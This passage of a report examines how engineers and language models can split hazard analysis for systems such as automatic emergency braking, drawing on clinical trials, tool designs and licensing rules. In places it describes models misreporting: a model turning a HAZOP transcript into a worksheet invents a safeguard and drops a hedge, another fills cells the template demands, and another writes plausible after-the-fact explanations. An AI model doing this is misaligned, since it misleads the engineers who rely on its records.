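None of the formulas includes a penalty for false entries. In the HAZOP test of four models on the same drawing, at most 37% of the scenarios were valid, so a reviewer would have had to read and reject most of the worksheet. Siddique's division of effort may include some of this work, but that division doesn't change with the number of false entries. The formulas also treat an analysis with 90 real hazards and 200 false ones the same as one with only the 90 real hazards, although engineers would derive needless requirements from any false hazards the reviewer missed.

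The coverage score also leaves out severity. An arrangement that overlooks ten nuisances gets the same score as one that overlooks ten potentially fatal hazards. A team might sensibly accept lower coverage if the expert spent their time on the hazards with the worst consequences.

The formulas also assume that every hazard is equally hard to find. Suppose 80 of the 100 hazards are familiar and 20 are unusual. The expert finds 95% of the familiar ones and 45% of the unusual ones, for a total of 85. The model finds 80% and 5%, for a total of 65. The overall rates match those in Siddique's example, but 11 of the 15 hazards the expert misses are unusual, and the model rarely finds unusual ones. With the same discounts as before, the model's contribution when the expert goes first falls from about five hazards to about two.

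The factors for the draft's effects can only reduce what a reviewer finds, so they leave out any new ideas the draft prompts. The formulas therefore assume that drafts do harm on balance and can't test whether this is true.

With a model that finds 65% of hazards, model-first does at least as well as the unaided expert if the reviewer finds at least 57% of the hazards missing from the draft. Siddique's values imply that the reviewer finds only 9%, so the true share could be much higher and model-first would still be a poor choice. That share may also change over time. Siddique conjectures that a draft narrows engineers' thinking strongly at first, then less as they learn to compensate, and perhaps more again once they become complacent.

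### Radiologists who answered first

Researchers in medicine have tested the order directly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings each one showed. One group saw the AI's estimates together with the image. The other recorded provisional answers, then revealed the estimates and could revise their answers.

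The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's estimates agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that saw its estimates immediately did only marginally better, because it accepted more of the AI's errors as well as more of its good advice.

Order had minimal effect for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the dog. This suggests that specialists think for themselves when they know the stakes are high, which is encouraging for hazard analysis. But a radiologist knows in advance which of the 33 findings are dangerous, while an engineer often learns how serious a hazard is only after working through its consequences.

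Radiologists who answered first rarely changed an answer after seeing that the AI disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in such cases, and they found the AI less useful. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and that reopening a finished analysis takes extra mental effort.

If engineers were equally reluctant, going human-first would lose most of its advantage. With an acceptance rate of 20% instead of 70%, Siddique's formula gives 0.86, barely more than the expert would find alone. However, accepting a suggestion should be easier for engineers. They often only have to add a row, whereas a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" has to admit a mistake about something already considered.

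Answering first did not make the radiologists slower, but this probably won't carry over to a full hazard analysis. Both groups had to answer the same 33 questions about each image, so seeing the AI's estimates early saved little work. A HARA drafted by the model can save weeks of writing, and an engineer who goes first gives up much of that saving.

The task resembles a hazard review more than a multiple-choice test does, in that a radiologist could miss a finding just by leaving an answer alone. Every answer started at "no", and only 91 of the 1,320 combinations of image and finding were truly present. But the list of findings was fixed, so the experiment can't show how order affects whether reviewers notice hazards that a form doesn't mention.

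The sample was also small, and the researchers deliberately chose many images on which radiologists disagree. They took the majority vote of 10 to 13 specialists as the correct answer, but those specialists agreed only weakly with one another (a kappa of 0.44).

Earlier experiments with lay participants, which Fogliato and colleagues summarise, gave mixed results. Green and Chen found that people made marginally better predictions when they had to answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance, but an earlier experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues found no difference. None of these experiments found an effect near the 22-point gap in Siddique's example.

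### Physicians who went second

A newer trial, *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), used a language model and asked for open answers. Seventy physicians each received up to six written cases. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps.

Twenty-seven physicians could read an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, using ordinary medical references, and then submitted them to the system with the case. In both groups the system could also compare the two analyses and criticise each diagnosis, and the physicians could discuss the comparison before giving a final answer.

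| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from about 2 points in favour of the physicians going first to almost 8 in favour of the AI going first. The trial had enough participants to detect a difference of 10 points, so it rules out a large overall advantage for either order on these cases but provides little evidence about small ones.

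The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient. The difference is statistically significant, but the plausible range is wide (1.1 to 16 points) and the researchers describe the whole trial as exploratory.

The AI-first result makes sense because the AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians without it. In Siddique's example, the expert is more capable than the model. Exam scores aren't coverage, but putting them into his formulas as h = 0.75 and m = 0.87 gives 0.88 for model-first and 0.86 for human-first. The medical result is therefore consistent with what the formulas predict when a model is better than the people who use it. No study has established that models are better than their users at finding hazards.

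The physicians who went first were much more willing to change their minds than the radiologists. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of about 146 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. The form of the advice may partly explain the difference. The radiologists saw a probability and a red triangle, while the physicians read a criticism of their diagnoses and had to decide explicitly whether to keep or revise them.

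Part of the gain may also come from looking at a case twice. The 75% score comes from the same 43 physicians' first answers, and the trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. Cases also took slightly longer when the physician went first, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 when the AI did. This difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

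The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and found that an ordinary language model gave physicians no significant benefit. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the design of their system. That is plausible, but their participants also had more experience with AI. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs.

### The model also follows the expert

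Experts who go first avoid being influenced by the model, but their answers can then influence its output. In a random sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list, which was supposed to be independent. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when it had already received the physician's answers. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

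The AI was instructed to disregard the physician's answers in its own analysis, but the answers still sometimes influenced it. An engineer therefore can't solve the problem just by telling a model to think independently.

These figures come closest to measuring v, which Siddique set at 0.3, but researchers can't estimate v from them. A high overlap shows that the AI repeated the physicians' diagnoses. To estimate v, researchers would have to count the correct diagnoses the AI would have added if it had not seen the physicians' answers. The 3% is also surprisingly low, given that the physicians in that group could have copied from the AI's list of five diagnoses.

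If the expert goes first in a hazard analysis, the danger is that the model's output will seem to confirm the expert's work when it doesn't. For example, an engineer might give the model a list of twelve contexts in which a brake command would be unsafe, and the model might return the same twelve with better wording plus one new one. The engineer may conclude that the list is nearly complete, even though the model mostly repeated it.

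When the expert goes first, coverage in Siddique's formula still can't fall below what the expert found alone, even if the expert's list completely constrains the model. This assumes the expert had the full time. When the model goes first and its draft strongly influences the reviewer, the team is left with little more than that draft.

An engineer can avoid influencing the model by asking it for hazards in a new session that contains the system description but not the expert's list. The two lists can then be compared as independent analyses, even if the expert finished first. However, the engineer will have more duplicates to sort through, and the model can't check particular entries in the expert's list for gaps.

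### Adding causes to an expert's fault tree

A model can find some gaps only if it has the expert's work. Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, propose an assistant that suggests new sub-causes for an existing fault tree. They reject having a language model generate the complete tree because they consider it essential that the analyst drives the analysis. Their example is a lane-keeping system, which steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane.

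An analyst might put "the car leaves its lane without correction" at the top of the tree and "the camera does not detect the lane markings" below it, with a dirty lens as a cause. A model could then suggest other causes, such as low sun or old markings that are still visible at roadworks. The analyst can judge each suggestion in its place in the tree and reject a bad one without changing the rest of the analysis.

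The analyst also has to decide how a new cause combines with the others, which takes more thought than adding a row to a list. Suppose a car locates its lane with a camera and a detailed map, and each fails independently on one trip in 100. The car fails to locate its lane on about two trips in 100 if it needs both, but on only one in 10,000 if either is enough. A model that suggests the right cause but connects it wrongly could therefore make the car look about 200 times safer than it is.

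Shentu and Trapp aim to extend the coverage and completeness of fault trees. An example with one system can show that a model adds causes an analyst left out. To show that the order of work is responsible for those additions, researchers would need a second group of analysts who start from a tree drafted by the model and have the same amount of time.

Siddique counts the assistant as a version of human-first and expects its benefit to depend on how closely the model follows the analyst's breakdown of the system. If the tree has branches for the camera, the steering motor and the software but none for the driver, a request for more sub-causes will probably produce more faults in those three parts. It may never turn up the driver who takes both hands off the wheel because the system has worked well for months. To find missing branches, an analyst could give the model only the event at the top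 and ask for its immediate causes before showing it the rest of the tree.

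## How can the work be divided at each step of an analysis?

A team can vary the order of work within a project. Siddique points out that a project contains dozens of separate analysis activities, and he recommends choosing an arrangement for each one according to the knowledge it needs. He also wants someone to review how the work is divided, because a team that mistakes safety reasoning for paperwork will hand it to the model.

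No published trial seems to have tested a complete division of this kind, so the allocation below, for the automatic emergency braking system, is a proposal. It draws on research into models' errors and reviewers' habits, and a team could defend a different choice at most steps.

### From losses to requirements

The expert starts with the losses, because the company and the people affected have to decide which harms they won't accept. The human baseline for the braking system contains only two, loss of property and harm to people. The expert then has the model write its own list in a new session, without showing it the first one. Tetteh and colleagues print four models' lists for emergency braking, each with 7 to 13 losses. All four include death or injury in a collision, property damage and environmental harm. Claude Sonnet 4's list also includes whiplash and rear-end collisions caused by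 needless braking, which Llama 3.3's list doesn't mention.

Before going on, the expert decides which losses count. The baseline already covers a rear-end collision as a loss of life and property, but listing it reminds the team to include the vehicle behind in the analysis. Loss of the driver's trust is harder to decide, because including it makes needless light braking a hazard, since annoyed drivers may switch the system off. Letting the model start this step would save perhaps an hour, and every later step depends on the result, so the case for doing so is weak even though the list is short and the four models agree on its core.

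The expert also draws the control structure first. Qi and colleagues note that this step relies on information about the system's internal structure, which a general-purpose model doesn't have unless someone supplies it. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), each controller in the diagram contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the controller's information about whatever it controls, and the algorithm turns that information into commands. For the braking computer, the process model might hold the car's speed and the distance to the nearest object. Writing this down now will make it easier for the expert to ask later how the information could be wrong.

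The model can then suggest controllers, commands and feedback that the diagram lacks. The expert accepts or rejects each suggestion and completes the diagram before moving on, because the next step examines only the commands in it. If the company has well-drawn architecture diagrams, a model could prepare the first version from them, since extracting components and signals is one of the tasks models do best. But these diagrams often cover the car's electronics and leave out the driver, as ChatGPT's control structure for the braking system did.

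For the brake command, the expert writes contexts for all four forms of unsafe control action before opening the model's list. The model adds further contexts, and the expert decides whether each one is real, which hazard it leads to, and whether any of the four forms doesn't apply. Qi and colleagues think this step depends heavily on the analyst's expertise, including knowledge of regulations and standards.

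The main argument against having the expert go first on every command is the time it takes. An analysis with 38 commands has 152 combinations of command and form, so at ten minutes each the expert would need about 25 hours. As a reasonable compromise, the expert can go first on commands that can injure someone directly and review the model's drafts for the rest, such as a command to store a fault code. The expert should decide which commands go in each group, because a dangerous command in the wrong group would get only a review.

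Causal scenarios explain how the system could reach a hazardous state, and the AI model can reasonably start this step. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes the two kinds of scenario in the *STPA Handbook*. In the first, the controller issues an unsafe command or fails to issue a necessary one. For example, heavy spray hides the car ahead, so the braking computer's process model shows a clear road and the computer doesn't command the brakes. In the second, the command is right but the car doesn't carry it out properly, perhaps because hydraulic pressure is low.

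The expert gives the model these two kinds as fixed headings, asks for several scenarios under each, and then decides which are possible in this design and whether the planned feedback would reveal them. A draft from the model should save more time here than at earlier steps, because this step tends to produce the most entries, and it should do less harm, because the expert has already framed the analysis. The expert should still write scenarios before the model does for the few most dangerous unsafe control actions, or where the likely cause is a driver's behaviour or a new technology. The braking experiment doesn't inform this choice, because Qi and colleagues left out the scenario and requirement steps, which the published baseline does not include.

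For the requirements, the expert first chooses the kind of safeguard, and the model then drafts the wording. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* reports that the models' safeguards in a HAZOP test leaned heavily towards procedures. If dirt blocks the radar, a model with the same tendency might require the driver to clean the sensor every week, while an engineer might require a second sensor.

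The expert has to supply or check any numbers in the constraints. Tetteh and colleagues instruct their model to put a measurable condition in every constraint, such as a warning within 200 milliseconds, and their software flags words like "adequate" and "timely" as errors. This makes constraints testable, but a model that has to give a number may give one that nobody has calculated. The model can safely write the first draft of a constraint that only reverses an unsafe control action, such as "the braking computer must not end braking while the car is still moving towards the obstacle".

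### Rating the braking hazard

Engineers rate hazardous events in a HARA, so they must first turn an unsafe control action into a hazardous event. For example, "A brake command comes when there is no risk of collision" might become full braking on a motorway with a truck close behind. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research improved how engineers structure and trace a HARA but left the ratings to expert judgment.

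The engineer should rate the event before seeing the model's ratings, because models often get ratings wrong and seeing a number first can bias the engineer toward it. If severity and controllability are both 3, an exposure of 3 gives ASIL C and an exposure of 4 gives ASIL D. How strict the requirements are then depends on how often a truck follows as closely as it does in this event, and the engineer should record the evidence for this before moving on. The engineer can use the model to find circumstances missing from the description, such as a downhill road, and reasons for a different rating.

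Fraunhofer IESE chose the opposite order for LASAR, which shows engineers the model's ratings and arguments first. This gives less experienced engineers arguments to examine, and the tool then saves writing by inserting the results into the HARA table. It could keep much of that benefit by showing the arguments but hiding the proposed ratings until the engineer has entered their own. The arguments might still influence the engineer, though probably less than a rating would.

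### An illustrative budget of expert hours

Siddique's example allows 40 hours for a safety analysis. The split below is illustrative. The hours don't come from a study, and a real braking system could need many times more.

| Step | Who starts | Expert hours before seeing the model's output | Expert hours with the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Expert | 2 | 1 |
| Control structure | Expert | 6 | 2 |
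| Unsafe control actions | Expert, for the dangerous commands | 6 | 4 |
| Causal scenarios | Model, except for the most dangerous actions | 3 | 6 |
| Requirements | Expert chooses the safeguard, model drafts | 3 | 2 |
| HARA ratings | Expert | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 23 | 17 |

If a manager cuts the total from 40 hours to 24, the 23 hours in the third column are the easiest to cut, because the finished tables may look much the same without them. Taking all 16 hours from that column would leave seven, and most steps would in effect begin with the model's draft. It would be better to keep the 11 hours for losses, hazards and control structure and take the 16 from the other 29. An engineer can add a missing scenario later, but if the control structure omits the vehicle behind, nobody working from it will have a reason to write a scenario involving that vehicle.

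### Fraunhofer IKS's Hazard Identification Tool

In the Hazard Identification Tool from Fraunhofer IKS, an engineer first writes a short account of the system and its context. The model expands this into a fuller description and a set of system-level requirements, which state what the system should do. The model proposes hazards, as short entries in a standard format, only after engineers have reviewed the description and requirements.

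The tool also adds passages from a collection of safety knowledge to the model's prompts (retrieval-augmented generation). It finds them with hypothetical document embeddings, a technique in which the model writes an imagined answer and the software searches for real passages that resemble it. This can help when an engineer's wording differs from that of the safety literature. But if the imagined answer leaves out a type of hazard, the search may also miss passages about it.

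The institute's HARA assistant, AS-PHALT, follows the same sequence and adds ratings. Fraunhofer IKS divides the work into three phases:

- The engineer corrects the requirements that the tool has derived from the system context.
- The model proposes hazards, guided by categories based on safety standards. The engineer removes duplicates, flags irrelevant entries and refines the list.
- The tool pre-assesses severity, exposure, probability of occurrence and avoidability for the reviewed hazards. From these it calculates a safety integrity level, the general industrial counterpart of the ASIL.

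Both tools give the engineer control over the analysis, because the model derives hazards from requirements that the engineer can correct. But the engineer writes only the short opening account, and the model drafts everything after that. An engineer who forgets to mention the night shift, when one person works alone, may not notice that it is also missing from the model's tidy two-page description. Teams that want more control could write the requirements themselves and start using the model in the second phase.

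Fraunhofer IKS evaluated its approach on a limited case from collaborative manufacturing. Its *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* describes a setting of this kind, in which a robot arm and a person assemble a product together. A mobile robot brings the parts, a camera monitors the area, and the arm pauses while the person works. The structured workflow produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than workshops, but its results were less complete than those experts produced without it. The gap may come from the experts spending less time as well as from the model's drafts.

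### Constitutional Meta-STPA and its slots

Constitutional Meta-STPA, the tool Tetteh and colleagues published in July 2026, uses ordinary code to control the structure of the analysis. The engineer supplies a description of the system with a list of possible commands. The model then proposes losses, hazards and a control structure in free text. The code uses that control structure to generate four slots per command, which the model fills or marks as not applicable. Each unsafe control action then gets a slot for a safety constraint.

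In interactive mode, the engineer can add to or revise the result after each step. The model is instructed to ask which items the engineer would add, remove, change or describe in more detail, and to name areas where it may have missed hazards. After the analysis, eight automatic checks look for problems such as missing types, unrecognised standards and overconfident phrases like "certification-ready".

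While errors remain, the tool will not create a PDF or email the report unless the engineer gives a written reason, which the tool stores word for word. It always writes a plain-text version so that the engineer can find and fix the errors. An engineer could presumably forward that version by hand, so the block prevents careless release better than deliberate release.

Filling every slot guarantees only that the analysis covers the commands in the control structure. Suppose the braking computer has two commands, "apply the brakes" and "warn the driver". The tool creates four slots for each command, and the model fills all eight. If the model left the driver out of the control structure, the analysis still counts as complete, even though it lacks the four slots for a driver who presses the accelerator and overrides the braking.

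The tool's own results show how much the control structure can vary between models. For emergency braking, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 152 unsafe control actions over three runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash 112, DeepSeek V3 63 and Llama 3.3 53. These counts appear to include slots that the model marked as not applicable. If so, at four slots per command, they correspond to about 38, 28, 16 and 13 commands. Each analysis covered its own control structure, but either some structures are less complete than others or some models split the same commands into many more parts. The longest structure therefore isn't necessarily the best, and an engineer has to compare each one with the actual car.

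A slot can also be complete without containing any analysis. In tests on three systems, including the braking system, eight of DeepSeek V3's answers were cut off, and the tool recorded those slots as not applicable. The record identifies them as fallbacks, but someone skimming the table could mistake them for engineering judgments.

Tetteh and colleagues tested how the model's instructions affect its answers. They wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations or skipped types, and ran each three times under five sets of instructions. On a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe), the average score rose from 1.03 without instructions to 1.85 with 21 principles written for hazard analysis. A general list of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant made almost no difference. Teams that write their own instructions should therefore make them specific to the method.

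Tetteh and colleagues ran no trial with engineers, so it is unknown whether engineers add hazards when the tool prompts them or type "none" and continue. Tetteh and colleagues also state that practising safety engineers have not scored the analyses or the answers to the 20 requests, and that the experiment with those requests covered only single answers, without any back-and-forth. The tool also has a batch mode that runs every step unattended.

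Requiring evidence as well as approval can strengthen a checkpoint. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes a written contract for each step. The contract lists the inputs that must exist before the step begins, the sources the model may use, the output it must produce, the conditions that stop the work, and the review that ends the step. Each claim also has a status, such as "unsupported" or "analyst judgement required".

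For the braking system, a contract could keep the model from proposing unsafe control actions until the expert has accepted the control structure. It could also keep a controllability rating marked "unsupported" until someone supplies data on drivers' reaction times. Hildebrandt developed this use of contracts for estimating operators' errors in nuclear plants and illustrates it only with a worked example, so its effect on real analyses is still unknown.

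### When the model writes up a HAZOP meeting

A HAZOP team can hold its discussion as usual and leave the clerical work to a model, which turns the transcript into a worksheet. Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models* claims that this cuts study time by over 50% while maintaining or improving the quality of the report. The claim comes from a vendor's webinar and rests on a comparative case study, so it needs independent confirmation. Siddique assumes a smaller time saving of 30%, and only on the auxiliary work.

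Kenexis says the method shortens meetings as well as paperwork. Some of that saving is harmless, since nobody has to wait while a scribe types. But a team that watches the scribe's words appear on a screen can correct them immediately, and the pause may give someone time to think of another cause. A company that tries the method should check whether its teams still discuss as many deviations.

The model can also change the safety content while it tidies the language. Suppose an engineer discussing low flow in a cooling line says, "The operator would probably notice the temperature going up." The model might write, "Safeguard: high-temperature alarm with operator response." This adds an alarm the team never mentioned and drops the word "probably". If the plant has no such alarm, the worksheet credits a safeguard that doesn't exist.

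Siddique calls this kind of boundary error semantic leakage. The model might also fill an empty consequence cell because the template requires an entry, merge two causes that the team kept apart, or leave out an objection that nobody resolved. Hildebrandt warns that a polished paragraph can hide that a rating or a timing judgment has no documentary basis.

A team can limit unsupported entries by telling the model to leave a cell blank when the transcript doesn't fill it, and to link every other cell to the passage it came from. Someone who attended the meeting should then check the worksheet. This is still output review, but it is easier than reviewing a model's own hazard analysis because the reviewer can compare every row with what people said. The reviewer can use the transcript to find hazards that the team discussed but the model dropped, though hazards that nobody mentioned will be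 missing from both the transcript and the worksheet.

### How direction turns into review

Expert direction takes time that these tools are supposed to save. Fraunhofer IKS's *AS-PHALT* promotes the assistant as a way to free experts for complex issues by automating "routine hazard identification and assessment tasks". This appeals to a company with few safety engineers, but the company has to know which hazards are routine before anyone has identified them. Even a team that begins by directing every step can gradually shift to reviewing the assistant's drafts without deciding to.

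Checkpoints fail when engineers approve entries in bulk. An engineer who accepts 152 unsafe control actions in 20 minutes has spent about eight seconds on each, which is hardly enough to read the context. A run of approvals seconds apart, with almost no additions or changes, is a sign of bulk approval. A better model could also reduce the number of corrections, so a team should look at the time spent as well as the edits. A log of both could later help show who was responsible for an entry.

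Reused prompts carry an old frame into a new project. If an expert carefully writes prompts for a small city car and a colleague runs them for a van that tows trailers, the work looks like expert direction, but nobody has set the frame for the van. The starter packs in Tetteh and colleagues' tool supply common losses, hazards and controllers for cars, medical devices, aircraft and industrial systems. They are meant to reduce invented content, but a team could easily accept them as the whole frame.

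An analysis that mentions features the new product lacks, or omits its new ones, may come from a stale prompt. The team can list what has changed since the last project and search the analysis for each item. For example, if a trailer is one of the changes and the word "trailer" doesn't appear, someone needs to revisit how the analysis was framed. Hildebrandt also recommends recording versions of reused prompts and testing them on reference cases with known traps. In one such case, a document the model needs is missing, and the model should report the gap.

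Workshops can shrink with each project, because managers see nothing in the finished table to warn them against another cut. Repeating the 40% cut in Siddique's example would reduce 40 hours to 24 and then to about 14. By then the team may only have time to go through the draft row by row.

One workshop that adds no hazards to the draft participants received beforehand might mean that the draft was good, but several in a row suggest that people have stopped searching. Siddique regards the time allowed for an analysis as a safety-critical decision, so a company could set it before anyone runs the model and require a written reason for any cut. The team could also spend the first hour of each workshop listing hazards without looking at the draft.

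## Who is accountable for an analysis partly written by a model?

The signature on a hazard analysis looks the same whether the engineer directed every step or skimmed a finished draft. After an accident, investigators want to know who is accountable for the analysis, who could have caught the error, and whether the records show this. When a small team works by hand, the accountable engineer usually could have caught the error. That is less likely when the engineer only reviews a model's output.

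Suppose the analysis of a van's automatic braking leaves out trailers. The van then brakes hard by itself on a wet bend, and its trailer swings into the next lane. Several people would have played some part in the omission.

| Person | Answerable for the gap? | Chance of catching it | Record that would show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who described the van to the model | To the employer | Good, because one line about the tow bar might have been enough | Dated versions of the description |
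| Engineer who reviewed the draft | To the employer | Poor, because no row mentioned a trailer | Hours spent and rows added |
| Manager who cut the work from 40 hours to 24 | To the employer | Fair, because the team might have found it in the lost hours | The old and new schedules |
| Principal engineer who signed | Yes, and personally if the work requires a licence | Poor, because this engineer saw only the finished table | Date of first involvement |
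| Supplier of the model | Depends on the contract and local law | Poor, because the supplier knew nothing about the van | Model version and prompts |

The company will usually be accountable for the van too, regardless of who signed the analysis. But among the individuals, the person most likely to be held accountable was one of those least able to prevent the gap.

If the principal engineer had directed the work, the team would probably have a reason for excluding trailers, such as the van having no tow bar in its first market. That may be a poor reason, but an investigator can test it. A signatory who only reviewed a draft has no reason to offer, because nobody decided anything about trailers. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much, since it can write a plausible explanation whether or not trailers played any part in the draft.

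It is easier to take responsibility for entries that are in the analysis than for entries that are missing. An engineer who reviews a controllability rating of 2 can think through what the driver would do and agree, and the judgment then becomes the engineer's own. The engineer can't do this for a missing entry, so the signature covers some reasoning that the engineer checked and some that never took place.

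Signing an analysis partly written by a model differs from signing another person's work, which engineers have always done. A senior engineer who signs a junior's analysis has usually set the task and talked to the junior along the way, and can still ask what the junior considered and dropped. The junior also answers for the work, at least to the employer. An engineer who uses a model has to compensate for these differences, mainly by setting the frame of the analysis and making the decisions at each step.

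### An ethics board judges two AI drafts

The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who had two jobs for one client. The first was to write a report on a contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site that A had observed for over a year. The second was to prepare plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure there. The mentor who used to check A's drafts had just retired.

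For the report, A gave the client's information to AI software and got a first draft after a few refining prompts. A then checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases and adjusted some of the wording. For the plans, A used a newly released AI drafting tool that A had never tried, gave the result a cursory review and adapted parts of it to the site. A didn't mention the AI in either case.

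The client thought the report was satisfactory, except that it read as if two people had written it. But the client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features required by local regulations. A had overlooked both problems.

The board found Engineer A's use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. A was competent in the subject, and the thorough review kept the text under A's direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft. But A had uploaded the client's private information without permission, which the board considered equivalent to publishing it, and hadn't documented the technical citations that the report needed. The privacy concern depends on where the software runs, because open-source software on the engineer's own computer needn't send data to anyone. It still applies to hazard analysis, since a useful prompt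 may contain the architecture of an unreleased car.

The board decided that it was unethical to seal the plans and give them to the client without having kept responsible charge of the AI drafting tool and its output, though using such tools was not unethical in itself. The board accepted that A had the necessary expertise and blamed the lack of oversight. It expected an engineer to give the tool guidelines and constraints, as one would give an intern, then to challenge its recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

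The board also concluded that A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. This is hard to reconcile with the board's discussion, where it argued that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents and that the code's rule on giving credit warranted disclosure. In its conclusion, the board only asks engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. That would be an awkward rule for hazard analysis, because an assessor who doesn't know that a model wrote the draft has no particular reason to ask how the team reviewed it.

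The opinion leaves open the more important question of whether reviewing an AI's output is enough for responsible charge. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement "from conception to completion" and excludes engineers who only review documents after someone else has prepared them. Read literally, this rules out relying on output review alone, however careful. Yet the board did not object on this ground to the report, most of which A reviewed after the AI had written it.

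The board may have been satisfied because A had gathered the material, knew the site and steered the draft with prompts, and so had in effect framed the analysis. Or it may have considered a thorough check enough. An engineer who spends a week checking a model's hazard table, without having framed the analysis, would satisfy the board only on the second reading. The first reading suits hazard analysis better, because a week of checking rows may still do little to find hazards missing from the table.

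### Responsible charge in North Carolina

In US engineering licensing, responsible charge is a legal condition for sealing a document. North Carolina's rule gives engineers less room than the ethics opinion does to rely on a review at the end. NCBELS (2024), the state's licensing board for engineers and surveyors, explains that an engineer may seal a document only after having been in responsible charge of the work "through direct control and personal supervision". The engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and be able to change, reject or approve it both while it is in progress and at the end. The engineer must exercise this control through examination, evaluation, communication and direction "throughout the development of the work".

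According to *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation by the board's assistant executive director (Evans, 2026), engineers must also know the scope and limitations of the work, be able to answer questions about the decisions made, keep the records and accept full responsibility. The engineer bears the burden of demonstrating responsible charge.

An engineer who drew the control structure for the braking system, decided which contexts counted and rejected some of the model's scenarios could meet these conditions without typing most of the rows, but one who first opened the file on the day of signing could not, even if every row was correct. The rule's distinction is therefore close to the one between direction and review, although it was written for delegation between people.

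The rule, as the legal publisher Justia reproduces it, applies these conditions in situations that include an engineer "delegating tasks to others". NCBELS's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which the board approved in July 2025, require a licensee who uses AI to maintain responsible charge over all aspects of the work, which largely settles whether a language model counts as one of the "others".

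The guidelines, as Evans summarises them, call for oversight of inputs, processes and outputs. Engineers may not use AI to expand their competence, so an engineer who has never analysed a braking system can't rely on a model for that expertise. The work must also be reproducible without AI. This makes sense for a calculation, which should give the same result by hand. For a hazard analysis, a workable interpretation is that the engineer could derive each entry, and defend each exclusion, from the design documents alone. It can't mean that a second team would produce the same list, because competent teams produce different lists even without a model.

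Other licensing bodies have made similar but less exact statements. In NCBELS's *NC Bulletin Fall 2025* (2025), the board's then chair, Brenda Moore, advises engineers in responsible charge to work with people who know AI software on developing methods for reviewing, validating and documenting its output. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, sets expectations for both individual engineers and companies that hold a permit to practise. It leaves the engineers responsible for judging what counts as substantive professional practice.

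These rules are weak at catching omissions early. Evans reports 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, covering surveyors and unlicensed people as well as engineers. Evans attributes 40% of the board's cases to public complaints and 12% to the board itself. When an analysis omits a hazard, the public has nothing to complain about until someone is hurt.

Licensing rules also cover only part of the field. North Carolina's licensing statute, the General Assembly's *Chapter 89C*, governs the practice of engineering in the state as the chapter defines it. Many US states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so a carmaker's HARA often carries no seal. The company's duties then come from product liability, its contracts and the safety standards it has agreed to follow. Such a company could still use the licensing rule as a model and require anyone who signs a HARA to have taken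 part in framing it.

### Does the EU AI Act require oversight of the assistant?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. It probably doesn't cover the usual hazard-analysis assistant, though it would otherwise be a natural source of duties for engineers who review a model's draft.

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk mainly if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use is on a separate list. That list includes recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure. A language model that a safety engineer uses to draft hazard tables isn't built into the van, and that use isn't on the list. If the van contained high-risk AI, any oversight duty would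 concern that AI, not the assistant used to analyse the van. The Act regulates AI inside vehicles mostly through vehicle approval law.

Who is accountable could change if a company connected its assistant to a running plant. A model that updates a HAZOP worksheet and adjusts alarm limits at a waterworks might count as a safety component of critical infrastructure, depending on what its supplier intended it for.

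### Qualifying the tool

Safety standards address the problem by assessing the tool. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, a company considers whether a malfunction of a software tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to reveal one. If it could, the company estimates how likely its process is to prevent or detect the malfunction. These two assessments determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. At level 1, the tool needs no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, the company has to justify trusting the tool, for example by testing it against its specification or evaluating how the supplier developed it.

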